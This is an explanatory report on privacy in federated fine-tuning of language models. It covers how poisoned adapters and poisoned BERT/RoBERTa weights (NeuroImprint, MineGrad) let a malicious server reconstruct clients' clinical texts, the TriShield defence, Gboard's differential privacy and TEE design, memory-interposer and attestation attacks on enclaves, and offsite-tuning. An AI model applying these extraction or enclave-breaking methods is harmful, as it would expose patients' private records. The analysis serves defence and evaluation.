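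Finally, the attack works only if the hospital does not look closely at what it receives. A layer whose 2,000 neurons all have identical weights is very unusual, and so are its biases. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could detect both.

### MineGrad: poisoning the model instead of adding a module

A hospital that insists on ordinary LoRA avoids NeuroImprint's module and gains some protection against DAGER. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that when the server sees only the gradients of LoRA's thin matrices, DAGER requires the batch to have no more tokens than the LoRA rank. Petrov and colleagues reported good reconstructions with LoRA at a rank of 256, but typical ranks are between 1 and 64.

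MineGrad gets around this limit by poisoning the pretrained model itself and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The hospital receives a model with a standard structure, but the server has rewritten its weights so that most layers pass the embeddings on unchanged. The server also replaces the position codes, the vectors that a model adds to embeddings to mark each token's place in the text. Each new code has very large values in a few entries, and no two positions use the same entries. The gradient for each column of a LoRA matrix is then a weighted sum of all the embeddings, dominated by the one at a chosen position. The server rescales that gradient, subtracts the position code and looks up the matching token. It can recover as many tokens from each block of the model as the LoRA rank, so four blocks at rank 4 yield 16 tokens.

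MineGrad needs no dataset that resembles the hospital's notes. With a rank of 4, it recovered 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly from BERT's smaller version and two versions of the related model RoBERTa, and slightly less well from BERT's larger version. With 64 texts per batch, it recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. Sami and colleagues also defeated secure aggregation by sending LoRA matrices filled with zeros to every client except the targets. With 100 clients, they recovered all the tokens in 16-token texts and 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. These texts are the length of a sentence, while NeuroImprint handled texts of up to 512 tokens, so NeuroImprint is the more serious threat to whole discharge summaries.

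MineGrad is also easier to notice, because a model whose layers mostly copy their input is useless for its task. Sami and colleagues argue that this may not matter, since the attack needs only one round and federated training often runs in the background without supervision. That is plausible for phones at night, but a hospital that had contracted for a working language model would be more likely to try it out. In their tests, the attack still worked after the smallest 99% of gradient entries were removed, and after noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 was added, but clipping the gradients stopped it. DP-SGD also clips gradients, so it might stop MineGrad even with little noise.

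### TriShield, a proposed defence

A month after NeuroImprint appeared, Wei (2026), in *TriShield*, proposed a defence that runs entirely at the client. It has three layers. Before training, the client scans the adapter for rows that are nearly constant or nearly identical to one another, and resets them to ordinary random values. The client then fills Adam's running averages by computing gradients on public text for three steps without changing any weights. The server does not know these averages, so it should no longer be able to work back from a neuron's single change. After training, the client filters its update. It computes gradients on public text, finds the few main directions $U_k$ in which they lie, and sends only the part of the update $\Delta$ that lies in those directions:

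$$\Delta^* = U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta.$$

Wei reports that this reduced reconstruction to 0% with an accuracy loss below 0.3%, but the experiments are much narrower than the claims. Wei measured reconstruction only on GPT-2, using a rebuilt version of the attack that occupied the eight rows of a LoRA matrix. Shi and colleagues' original attack uses thousands of neurons beside the embedding layer, and they had ruled out using LoRA for this. On a second model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, Wei ran only the scan, which found all 128 planted rows. The reconstruction and accuracy figures for that model are projections.

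The accuracy loss is a projection for GPT-2 too. In the only direct measurement, training accuracy on 15 examples fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. That is a difference of one example, too small to show whether the filter affects accuracy. Wei's proof that the filter doesn't reduce accuracy assumes that everything the model needs to learn lies in the directions found with public text. In the experiment, 32 public texts yielded about three such directions, and the filter kept roughly 12% of the gradient. A hospital's notes may well contain something that those texts do not, which is the usual reason for training on such notes.

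TriShield added 72% to the time of a training round on an ordinary processor, nearly all of it from the second and third layers. Wei estimates that the overhead would be less than 5% on a graphics card.

The second layer would probably do little against the original attack. In Shi and colleagues' module, each text activates at most one neuron, so 32 public texts would fill the averages of at most 32 of the 2,000 neurons. The rest would still have empty averages when the hospital's notes arrived. If the hospital trains with SGD, there are no averages to fill, and NeuroImprint also produces its best copies with SGD.

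Wei tested five attackers who adapt, but designed all of them. The scan caught three. The fourth used random rows of normal size and evaded the scan, but it recovered nothing even without a defence. The fifth hid each example in a sparse code with normal-looking rows. It also evaded the scan, and only the filter stopped it. With a looser filter, it recovered four of eight examples. Wei argues that no attacker can hide examples inside the directions that the filter keeps, because gradients useful for the task reflect the data as a whole rather than individual texts. DAGER is a counterexample to the general claim, since it recovers individual texts from the gradients of honest training. An update with only three free directions can carry little text, but the restriction also limits what the provider's model can learn from the hospital.

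### Inspecting and comparing what the server sends

The most convincing part of TriShield is its scan, which took 15 milliseconds, or 0.5% of a training round. Shi and colleagues also recommend checking where an adapter comes from and auditing it before use. A hospital can go further and refuse all custom modules. If it builds a standard LoRA adapter with its own code and accepts only numbers of the right shape from the provider, the provider cannot insert NeuroImprint's memorisation layer or activation function. The drawback is that the provider can no longer introduce a new kind of adapter without a review.

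This does not stop MineGrad, which uses standard LoRA. Sami and colleagues call for a way to authenticate models, but a signature would not help here because it proves only who sent the file, and the sender is the attacker. Testing the model on a few ordinary texts before training would be more useful, because MineGrad's poisoned model would fail. An attack that used standard LoRA, as MineGrad does, but preserved the model's performance, as NeuroImprint does, would pass. Sami and colleagues suggest stealthier attacks that preserve training performance as future work.

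Hospitals can also check that they have all received the same files. Each computes a short fingerprint of its model and adapter, and they compare them over a channel that the provider does not control. They must repeat this in every round, since a single inconsistent round is enough for either attack. The comparison takes almost no computation, but it requires the hospitals to know and contact one another. Alternatively, the provider could run its server code in a trusted execution environment, and the hospitals could use attestation to verify that the server is running a program that sends everyone the same files.

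If every hospital received an identical file, the provider could not single one out, but it could still plant the same working module everywhere. That module would then have to record the notes of all ten hospitals at once. With 8,000 notes and 2,000 neurons, the chance that a note has an interval to itself falls from 67% to about 2%. To restore the ratio of two neurons per note, the provider would need 16,000 neurons and a module of about 1.6 gigabytes, which is harder to pass off as a lightweight adapter. Any recovered notes would not include the hospital's name unless it appeared in the text.

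## Google's keyboard models: noise, secure aggregation and trusted hardware

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones, uses small language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing errors. Google trains these models on what millions of people type, so it has to protect that text. It does not try to keep the models' weights secret, and it sends each finished model to every phone that uses it. The possible attackers are Google itself, which runs the server, and anyone who examines a finished model.

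Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first trials of federated learning in Gboard to 2017 and the first formal guarantees of differential privacy to 2022. Since 2025, Google has also moved parts of the work into trusted execution environments.

### One training round with clipping and noise

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained with differential privacy. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and each round of federated averaging uses at least 6,500 phones. The guarantee covers all the training data from a phone rather than a single record, so it does not weaken as the number of messages grows. For a person with one phone, this is user-level differential privacy.

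To achieve this, each phone limits the length of its entire update. For the British English model, Google set the limit at 5. A phone whose update has a length of 20 multiplies every entry by 0.25, which reduces the length to 5, while a phone whose update has a length of 3 changes nothing. The server adds up the 6,500 updates. It then adds a separate random number to each entry of the total, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 × 5 = 35, and divides the result by 6,500.

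The noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 35/6,500, or about 0.0054. A single phone can change an entry by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, which is one-seventh of the noise's standard deviation. But if the phones' updates raise an entry by 0.02 on average, that change is still visible through the noise.

The ratio of 7 is called the noise multiplier. Xu and colleagues compared this setting with rounds of 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54. The noise in the average was the same, and the final models were about equally good. But with 500 phones, the noise was only about half the most that one phone could contribute. Larger rounds therefore improve privacy without reducing accuracy, but they require more computation.

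A federation of ten hospitals cannot copy this scheme directly. If each hospital counted as one client, the same noise would have a standard deviation of 3.5 in every entry of the average, which is too much for the model to learn anything. The hospitals would have to protect each patient instead, with every hospital clipping the combined contribution of each patient's notes.

### Adding up the loss over thousands of rounds

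Every noisy result reveals a little about the phones behind it. Google measures this loss with a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter, $\rho$. Its advantage is that the losses from successive results simply add up. One result with noise multiplier $z$ costs

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2z^2},$$

which is about 0.01 for a multiplier of 7 and 1.7 for a multiplier of 0.54.

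The total also depends on how often a phone takes part. DP-SGD gives strong guarantees partly because it picks participants at random, which leaves an attacker unsure who took part. Google cannot pick phones this way because a phone joins only while it is charging and on an unmetered network. Xu and colleagues therefore used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which doesn't need random selection. It adds noise to running totals of all the updates so far, so part of the noise from one round cancels in later rounds. But each update enters several of these noisy totals, so it adds more than 0.01 to the privacy total. A timer on the phone also stops it from training again for two to six days.

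The German next-word model trained for 930 rounds, in which no phone took part more than four times, and ended with a $\rho$ of 0.48. A standard formula converts this to the more familiar $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the German model's $\epsilon$ is about 7.1, and tighter calculations give slightly lower values. Xu and colleagues published $\epsilon$ values between 5.13 and 9.56 for seven models that re-rank candidate words. At these values, one phone could, in the worst case, make some result 170 to 14,000 times more likely. Real attackers should learn much less, because the bound assumes an attacker who sees the model after every round and knows all the other phones' data. Still, the formal guarantee is weak. Xu and colleagues point out that $\rho$ is below the 2.6 that the US Census Bureau has used, but the Bureau's figure is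 also a loose bound.

The table shows some of the next-word models. The last column gives the change in the share of suggestions users accepted when Google tested each model against its predecessor on real phones.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds for one phone | $\rho$ | Predecessor | Change in suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | Word-frequency model | +3.99% |
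| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | Word-frequency model | +8.28% |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | Neural network without DP | +0.19% |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | Neural network without DP | −0.39% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | Neural network without DP | +0.18% |

Small populations get weaker protection. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone can go at most 128 rounds between turns, so the Portuguese model had to reuse phones often. With 16.6 million phones, the gap can exceed 2,500 rounds. The timer also matters. A second US English model, with a timer of six days instead of two and about half as many rounds, had a $\rho$ of only 0.25.

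Differential privacy appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, since the models that replaced neural networks trained without it did about as well. But Google had also pretrained the new models on public web text, which may have hidden part of the loss. In one test, pretraining shortened training by about 1,000 rounds.

### What a finished model remembers

Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for only two models, in US English and European Spanish, and found it notably slower. Secure aggregation passes on the exact total of users' updates, so any trace of one person's typing in that total goes into the model. Differential privacy limits the size of that trace.

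Models that do not generate text can also memorise their training data. NIST describes an attack that reconstructed training images from a trained model whose only task was to recognise objects. Researchers do not yet know why neural networks memorise examples, or whether they must do so to work well.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn only whether a certain record was in the training data, not to recover its full text. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on, so an attacker can compare the model's error on a suspected note with its errors on similar notes. If a hospital trained a model only on notes from HIV patients, confirming that a patient's note was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis.

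Differential privacy limits this attack too. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data, and $\delta$ is negligible, the result can raise that confidence to at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

This is 73% for an $\epsilon$ of 1, but 99.4% for 5.13 and 99.99% for 9.56. At Gboard's published values, the proof alone does not rule out confident membership inference, so some of the reassurance has to come from experiments. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work at Google that tested directly for memorisation in a model trained with clipping and noise but without a formal guarantee.

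Differential privacy also does not hide facts that many users share. If 3,000 employees type the code name of an unreleased product, the model may learn it because the name does not depend on any one phone. A hospital's model might reveal that one clinic treats many overdoses, or pick up a hereditary disease that appears in the notes of several relatives. The noise does not protect the server's weights either.

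### From trusting the operator to trusting the hardware

In the 2023 system, users had to trust Google to add the noise and to handle the updates as promised. Phones could add the noise themselves, but if each added enough to protect itself without the others' noise, the noise in the combined update would be about 80 times as large (the square root of 6,500).

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes trusted execution environments as a solution. It also describes how an operator could cheat even with a correct program. The operator could run the same analysis 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the noise to a tenth. It could run the analysis once with a target's data and once without, and compare the results. It could also restore the system to an earlier state, erasing its record of what it had already released.

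The design that Google now uses has five steps:

1. Google starts a key service inside a TEE. The service generates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a statement that links the public key to the firmware, operating system and program it has loaded.
2. Google offers the phone a task and an access policy, which lists the programs that may ever process the upload. The phone checks the signed statement. It also checks that the key service's program and the policy both appear in a public log whose entries nobody can alter unnoticed.
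3. The phone encrypts its data with the public key, binds the policy to it and uploads it.
4. A second TEE asks for the decryption key. The key service checks its attestation and releases the key only if the program is one that the policy allows.
5. The program processes the data and adds the noise inside the TEE. Only the noised result leaves unencrypted.

Google publishes the source code of the programs that matter for privacy. Anyone can compile it and compare the result's fingerprint with the one in the log. For model training, the policy contains the entire Python program. An example in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a line that caps $\rho$ at 0.58.

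The key service also records what each program has already released, which prevents repeated runs. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a noised model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from its encrypted records of rounds 200 to 205 but not from earlier ones, because restarting from an earlier round would release the round 200 model a second time with fresh noise.

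If the hardware works as intended, users no longer need to trust Google to run the program it described, add the noise or leave the uploads unread. They still depend on the chip manufacturer and on the software on their own phone, which selects and encrypts the data. They also depend on outsiders to read the log and notice if a published program adds too little noise, because the log makes a bad policy discoverable but does not prevent Google from publishing one.

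### Gboard and Recorder since 2025

Google first used this design in Gboard to find new words the keyboard should know. The program limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts the words, adds noise to the counts and keeps only words whose counts exceed a threshold. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the previous method took weeks.

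The earlier method added noise on the phone, with an $\epsilon$ of 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at the uploads, or 70 per week by simple addition. The new method has an $\epsilon$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, per phone per week. An attacker who starts with 50% confidence in a guess about a phone's data can reach at most 75% from one week's results. However, this stronger guarantee fails if the TEE fails, whereas the earlier one didn't depend on the server's hardware. The budget also renews every week, so the bound for a year is much looser.

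In October 2025, Google extended the design to Recorder, its app for recording and transcribing speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, sorts users' transcripts into topics inside a TEE. Only noised topic counts leave the TEE, with an $\epsilon$ of 1 per user. Developers can change Gemma's prompt without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the program adds noise to the counts whatever the prompt is.

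Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Google was training Gboard's models this way too. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and all the training takes place on Google's servers. This reverses the original idea of federated learning, which kept the data on the phone and sent the model there. Daly and colleagues define federated learning by who controls the data and what others can do with it, rather than by where the computation happens.

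The new system makes it easier for phones to take part. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. With the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the training used all of it.

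The new system also needs less noise for a given privacy guarantee. Once all the uploads are on the server, the program can use each of them equally often and space the uses as far apart as possible. For an English model with 11.8 million uploads, it used each upload at most three times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, a phone could take part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. To reach a $\rho$ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, and the old one would have needed 9.54.

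Google compared the best English model from the new system with the one then in use, in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not differ meaningfully between the groups. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and $\rho$ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. By the formula above, with a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, $\epsilon$ fell proportionally less, from about 8.3 to 4.7, which reduces the factor by which one phone can change a result's probability from about 4,000 to about 100.

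Such a system would remove the hospital's update, which gradient inversion needs, and with it the altered adapters that get past secure aggregation. It would also partly let the hospital withdraw a note, because the key service deletes its keys after a set time, for example 30 days, after which nobody can decrypt the notes. But if the hardware failed, the provider could read the notes directly, without reconstructing them. For this reason, Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation, though they leave it to future work.

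Scale is the other limitation. Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need graphics processors (GPUs). A LoRA adapter can have 10 million parameters or fewer, but training it still requires running the full foundation model inside the TEE.

### Running the provider's weights on someone else's machine

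The same mechanism can protect the provider's weights if the provider sends them encrypted to a TEE at the hospital. The provider releases the decryption key only if the attested program will not reveal the weights. The hospital's notes enter the TEE without leaving the building, and only answers or a trained adapter come out. Daly and colleagues mention an existing system of this kind, Intel's OpenFL, which also lets the server confirm that a client ran the agreed training code before accepting the client's update.

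Alternatively, both parties can rent a TEE from a cloud company, so that neither controls the machine. The provider uploads encrypted weights, the hospital uploads encrypted notes, and each releases its key after checking the same attestation.

A large language model needs GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains how Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to offer this protection on a large scale, works with a TEE on the main processor. The two chips encrypt everything they exchange, which causes much of the slowdown. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It also does not encrypt the direct links between GPUs, so traffic between them has to take a slower route through the main processor. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

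Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much protection slows the newer chips by running the same workloads with and without it on one machine. A well-configured system lost 1% to 3% of its throughput when answering queries. Standard software lost 30% to 40%, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to avoidable settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures. The slowdown also grows with the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data with one another, so protection could slow fine-tuning across several GPUs more than it slows running the model.

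### Shielding only part of a model

Many client devices have an ordinary GPU and a small TEE on the main processor. Partial shielding keeps a few secrets in the TEE and runs the rest of the model, disguised, on the unprotected GPU. One scheme, NNSplitter, replaces 0.002% of the weights with false values and stores the corrections in the TEE.

GroupCover, a 2024 paper proposing another scheme, showed how to recover such weights. The weights of a trained model form a smooth curve when sorted by size. Replaced weights show up as clusters that disturb the curve, so an attacker can find them and retrain only those. Disguising every weight is not always enough either, because many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones and their weights still resemble the originals. An attacker can match each disguised piece to its public counterpart and undo a simple disguise.

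In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) try to prevent this matching in image-recognition models. These models consist largely of kernels, small grids of weights that slide across an image. The scheme subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys and shuffles the order.

Suppose the kernels and input are single numbers instead of grids. The real kernel is 7, the random kernel is 8 and the secret coefficient is 0.5. The GPU receives the random kernel, 8, and the disguised kernel, 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3. It multiplies each by the input, 2, and returns 16 and 6. The TEE, which holds the coefficient, computes 6 + 0.5 × 16 = 14, the correct product of 7 and 2. The TEE also masks the input with random numbers and removes their effect afterwards.

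Zheng and colleagues divided the accuracy of an attacker's copy by that of a copy trained only on the model's answers. The ratio was 2.60 without protection, 2.25 for Soter (an earlier scheme that disguises all the weights), 1.14 for GroupCover and 0.56 for the new scheme. Lowering the ratio below 1 adds no practical protection, because an attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and learn from the answers. The new scheme ran at about 71% of the speed of an undisguised model split between TEE and GPU, while GroupCover ran at 56%.

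These results call for caution. To save computation, the scheme subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer. If a second real kernel is 10, its disguised version is 6, and the two disguised kernels differ by 3, just as the real ones do. An attacker who can separate the real kernels from the decoys therefore learns everything about the layer except one shared mixture. Zheng and colleagues do not include this attack in their list. The paper also appears unfinished, with a placeholder in the abstract next to its main performance figure. Zheng and colleagues tested only small image classifiers and left the attention layers of language models to future work. A fully protected GPU is the safer choice for the provider's model.

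### Physical attacks on memory

All of these designs depend on the TEE keeping its contents secret. In 2025, several groups showed that someone with physical access to the machine can break that secrecy cheaply. They used an interposer, a small board that plugs in between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker observe or alter the signals. The memory contents are encrypted, but server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are.

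KU Leuven announced one of these attacks, Battering RAM, in September 2025. The board cost less than 50 euros and defeated protections from both Intel and AMD, but only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. A month later, TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

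In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues exposed data on one machine and extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, even with all security updates installed. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation for any other computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work on an unprotected GPU. A dishonest provider could therefore extract a key from one of its own processors and use it to convince hospitals that an ordinary server was a TEE.

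Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

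*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that interferes with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it. An interposer built from $159 of parts drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The encryption does not detect this, because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, the researchers read a victim's memory and forged attestations. An optional, stricter mode of TDX prevents the reading but not the forgery. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the interposer.

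### Attacks through software alone

Other recent attacks need no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) watched which parts of memory a protected virtual machine used while it split a prompt into tokens. On Intel TDX, an operator can infer the tokens from this pattern without decrypting anything. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the reconstructed and original prompts. A protected GPU does not prevent this, because the main processor splits the prompt before the GPU receives anything. For a hospital, the prompt could be a patient's note. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose pattern of memory use does not depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable.

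Google's system runs partly on SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which the operator's software interferes with SEV-SNP's start-up, allowing the operator to read and change protected memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors, which recovers data from protected machines through traces left in the cache.

Software attacks are easier to contain when the manufacturer can issue an update. Google's access policies set a minimum version for AMD's security firmware, and the key service denies keys to machines running older versions. This requirement does not prevent a physical attack with an interposer. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their guarantees, and Google operates the system, so a Google employee with access to the servers remains a possible attacker.

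Attestation can also fail even when the processor and its keys are uncompromised. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can divert a connection so that a client checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

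These attacks make the machine's location important. A TEE at the hospital protects the provider's weights poorly if the provider considers the hospital a possible attacker, because the hospital can open the server at any time. A TEE at the provider exposes the hospital's notes to the provider in the same way. If the TEE is in a third company's data centre, either party would need help from someone inside to attack it. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. A list of approved processors would also stop a provider from using a key extracted from a chip not on the list.

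## Offsite-tuning: sending clients a compressed stand-in for the model

A trusted execution environment lets the hospital train with the provider's real weights, but the hospital can physically attack the machine. In offsite-tuning, the provider keeps the full model and sends the hospital a smaller, weaker copy to train with. The provider's weights need protection from the hospital, which is the attacker here. Even a semi-honest hospital is a threat, because it can keep every file it receives and study them later.

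### How offsite-tuning works

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, give a hospital as an example of a user. It could adapt a language model to its patient records without sharing them with the model's owner. Suppose the provider's model is OPT-1.3B, one of the models they tested, which has 1.3 billion parameters in 24 layers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider divides the model into four end layers, two at each end, and a middle of 20 layers.
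2. It drops 12 of the middle layers. The other eight, spaced evenly and always including the first and last of the middle, form the emulator.
3. It trains the emulator to imitate the full middle, a technique known as distillation.
4. It sends the end layers and the emulator to the hospital, which trains the end layers on its notes and leaves the emulator frozen.
5. The hospital returns the trained end layers, and the provider plugs them into the full model in place of the old ones.

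For the distillation, the provider runs general text through the first two layers, which produces hidden representations $x_1, \dots, x_N$. It feeds these to both the full middle $E$ and the emulator $E^*$, and adjusts the emulator to reduce the average squared difference between their outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E^*(x_i) - E(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

The table shows what each side holds as the work proceeds.

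| Stage | Provider holds | Hospital holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 24 original layers | Notes |
| After the provider sends its files | 24 original layers; emulator | Notes; 4 original end layers; 8-layer emulator |
| After the hospital's training | 24 original layers; emulator | Notes; original and trained end layers; emulator |
| After the hospital returns its work | 24 original layers; emulator; 4 trained end layers, and so the adapted model | Notes; original and trained end layers; emulator |

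To train the first two layers, the hospital needs a gradient that has passed back through all the later ones, which the emulator approximates. The emulator must be accurate enough for the trained layers to fit the original middle, but not so accurate that the hospital can use it in place of the provider's model. Xiao and colleagues also tried pruning (deleting individual weights) and quantization (storing weights with less precision), but the resulting emulators performed almost as well as the plugged-in model. Emulators made by dropping layers performed clearly worse than the plugged-in model.

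The method also reduces the computation and memory the hospital needs for training. With LoRA in the end layers, OPT-1.3B trained 6.5 times as fast as with full fine-tuning. Much of that gain came from LoRA, but offsite-tuning was still 2.5 times as fast as LoRA on the full model and used half the memory.

### Three conditions for a useful emulator

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adopts three conditions from the original paper. The plugged-in model must beat the untuned full model, or the training was pointless. It must also beat the emulator with its trained end layers, or the hospital could keep the emulator instead. Finally, it must come close to full fine-tuning, so that the provider and the hospital don't lose too much accuracy to keep the data and weights secret.

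ScaleOT tries to meet these conditions better by choosing layers according to their importance. It repeatedly swaps half of the model's layers for small substitute networks (harmonizers) and measures the prediction error on held-out text. When the error is below average, it raises the importance scores of the layers that stayed in. The client trains the highest-scoring layers, wherever they are in the model, and harmonizers replace the lowest-scoring quarter. ScaleOT then compresses the attention weights of the remaining layers into pairs of thin matrices, which weakens the emulator more than it harms the plugged-in model.

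The table gives the percent accuracy of both methods on three question-answering tests and their average accuracy over eight tests. OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions, and WebQuestions contains factual questions. "Emulator" means the emulator with its trained layers.

| Model | Task | Untuned | Offsite-tuning: emulator | Offsite-tuning: plugged in | ScaleOT: emulator | ScaleOT: plugged in | Full fine-tuning |
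|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | OpenBookQA | 23.0 | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT2-XL | SciQ | 83.2 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT2-XL | WebQuestions | 1.5 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| GPT2-XL | Average of eight | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | OpenBookQA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | SciQ | 84.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
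| OPT-1.3B | WebQuestions | 4.6 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | Average of eight | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

On average, both methods meet all three conditions, and ScaleOT comes closer to full fine-tuning. But the full model's advantage over the emulator can be very small. With the original method, it was less than one percentage point on SciQ for both models and in all twelve of Xiao and colleagues' image recognition tests. They attribute the image recognition results to the tasks being easy enough for small models. A hospital that needed only a narrow classifier might well keep the emulator and never return the trained layers.

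The conditions allow the tuned emulator to outperform the untuned full model, and on average it did so by three to five points. The hospital therefore gets a model that does its task better than the provider's original and that it can run without the provider.

Distillation makes this problem worse by narrowing the gap between the plugged-in model and the emulator. Xiao and colleagues measured GPT2-XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Without distillation, the plugged-in model scored 19.69, hardly better than the untuned model's 20.44, while the tuned emulator scored 30.48. Distillation improved the plugged-in model's score to 14.94, but it also improved the emulator's to 17.64, which cut the gap by three-quarters. ScaleOT involves a similar trade-off. Without the compression of attention weights, its GPT2-XL emulator scored higher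 than the plugged-in model on the reading-comprehension test RACE (43.4% against 42.6%).

Neither paper reports full fine-tuning results for models of around 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown how close the plugged-in versions come to full fine-tuning at that size. LLaMA-7B's average accuracy rose from 49.8% without tuning to 54.1% with offsite-tuning and to 58.2% with ScaleOT.

### What the emulator reveals about the original

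Both papers measure model privacy by the performance gap between the emulator and the plugged-in model. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) turns this gap into a formal objective and derives a compression method that keeps the gradients of the trained layers close to those of the original model while letting the emulator's loss rise. The analysis covers gradients and losses but does not bound what a client can learn about the original weights.

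A performance gap is a poor substitute for such a limit. Suppose a provider sent a hospital its full model with one layer overwritten by random numbers. The model would probably perform terribly, creating a wide gap, but the hospital would still have exact copies of all the other layers.

Real emulators also contain much of the original model. Xiao and colleagues did not have the computing power to use distillation for OPT-6.7B, so their client received exact copies of 22 of its 32 layers. Distillation changes the copied layers, but they start as the provider's own weights, and the papers do not measure how much they change.

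ScaleOT gives the client even more of the model. It compresses only the attention parts of layers, not the larger feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. A client working with GPT2-XL therefore gets the feed-forward weights of 36 of the 48 layers unchanged. Together with the trainable layers and the embeddings, these make up more than half of the model's weights.

The hospital could also try to repair the emulator. ScaleOT trains its harmonizers to predict the next word in ordinary text, a task that does not require the outputs of the layers they replace. A hospital could therefore insert similar networks where layers are missing and train them on public text. This would not recover the provider's exact weights, but a working substitute may be enough for a competitor. If the hospital can query the finished model, it can also train on the answers, as in attacks that copy a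 model from its outputs.

Xiao and colleagues say that future research should investigate whether a client can reconstruct the full model from the emulator and end layers. A brief literature search found no later paper that attempts this reconstruction, but that is weak evidence of safety because researchers may not have tried. In *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) acknowledge that an emulator leaks information about the original model. They also leave measuring the risk to later work, and use the number of layers the client receives as a rough indicator of it.

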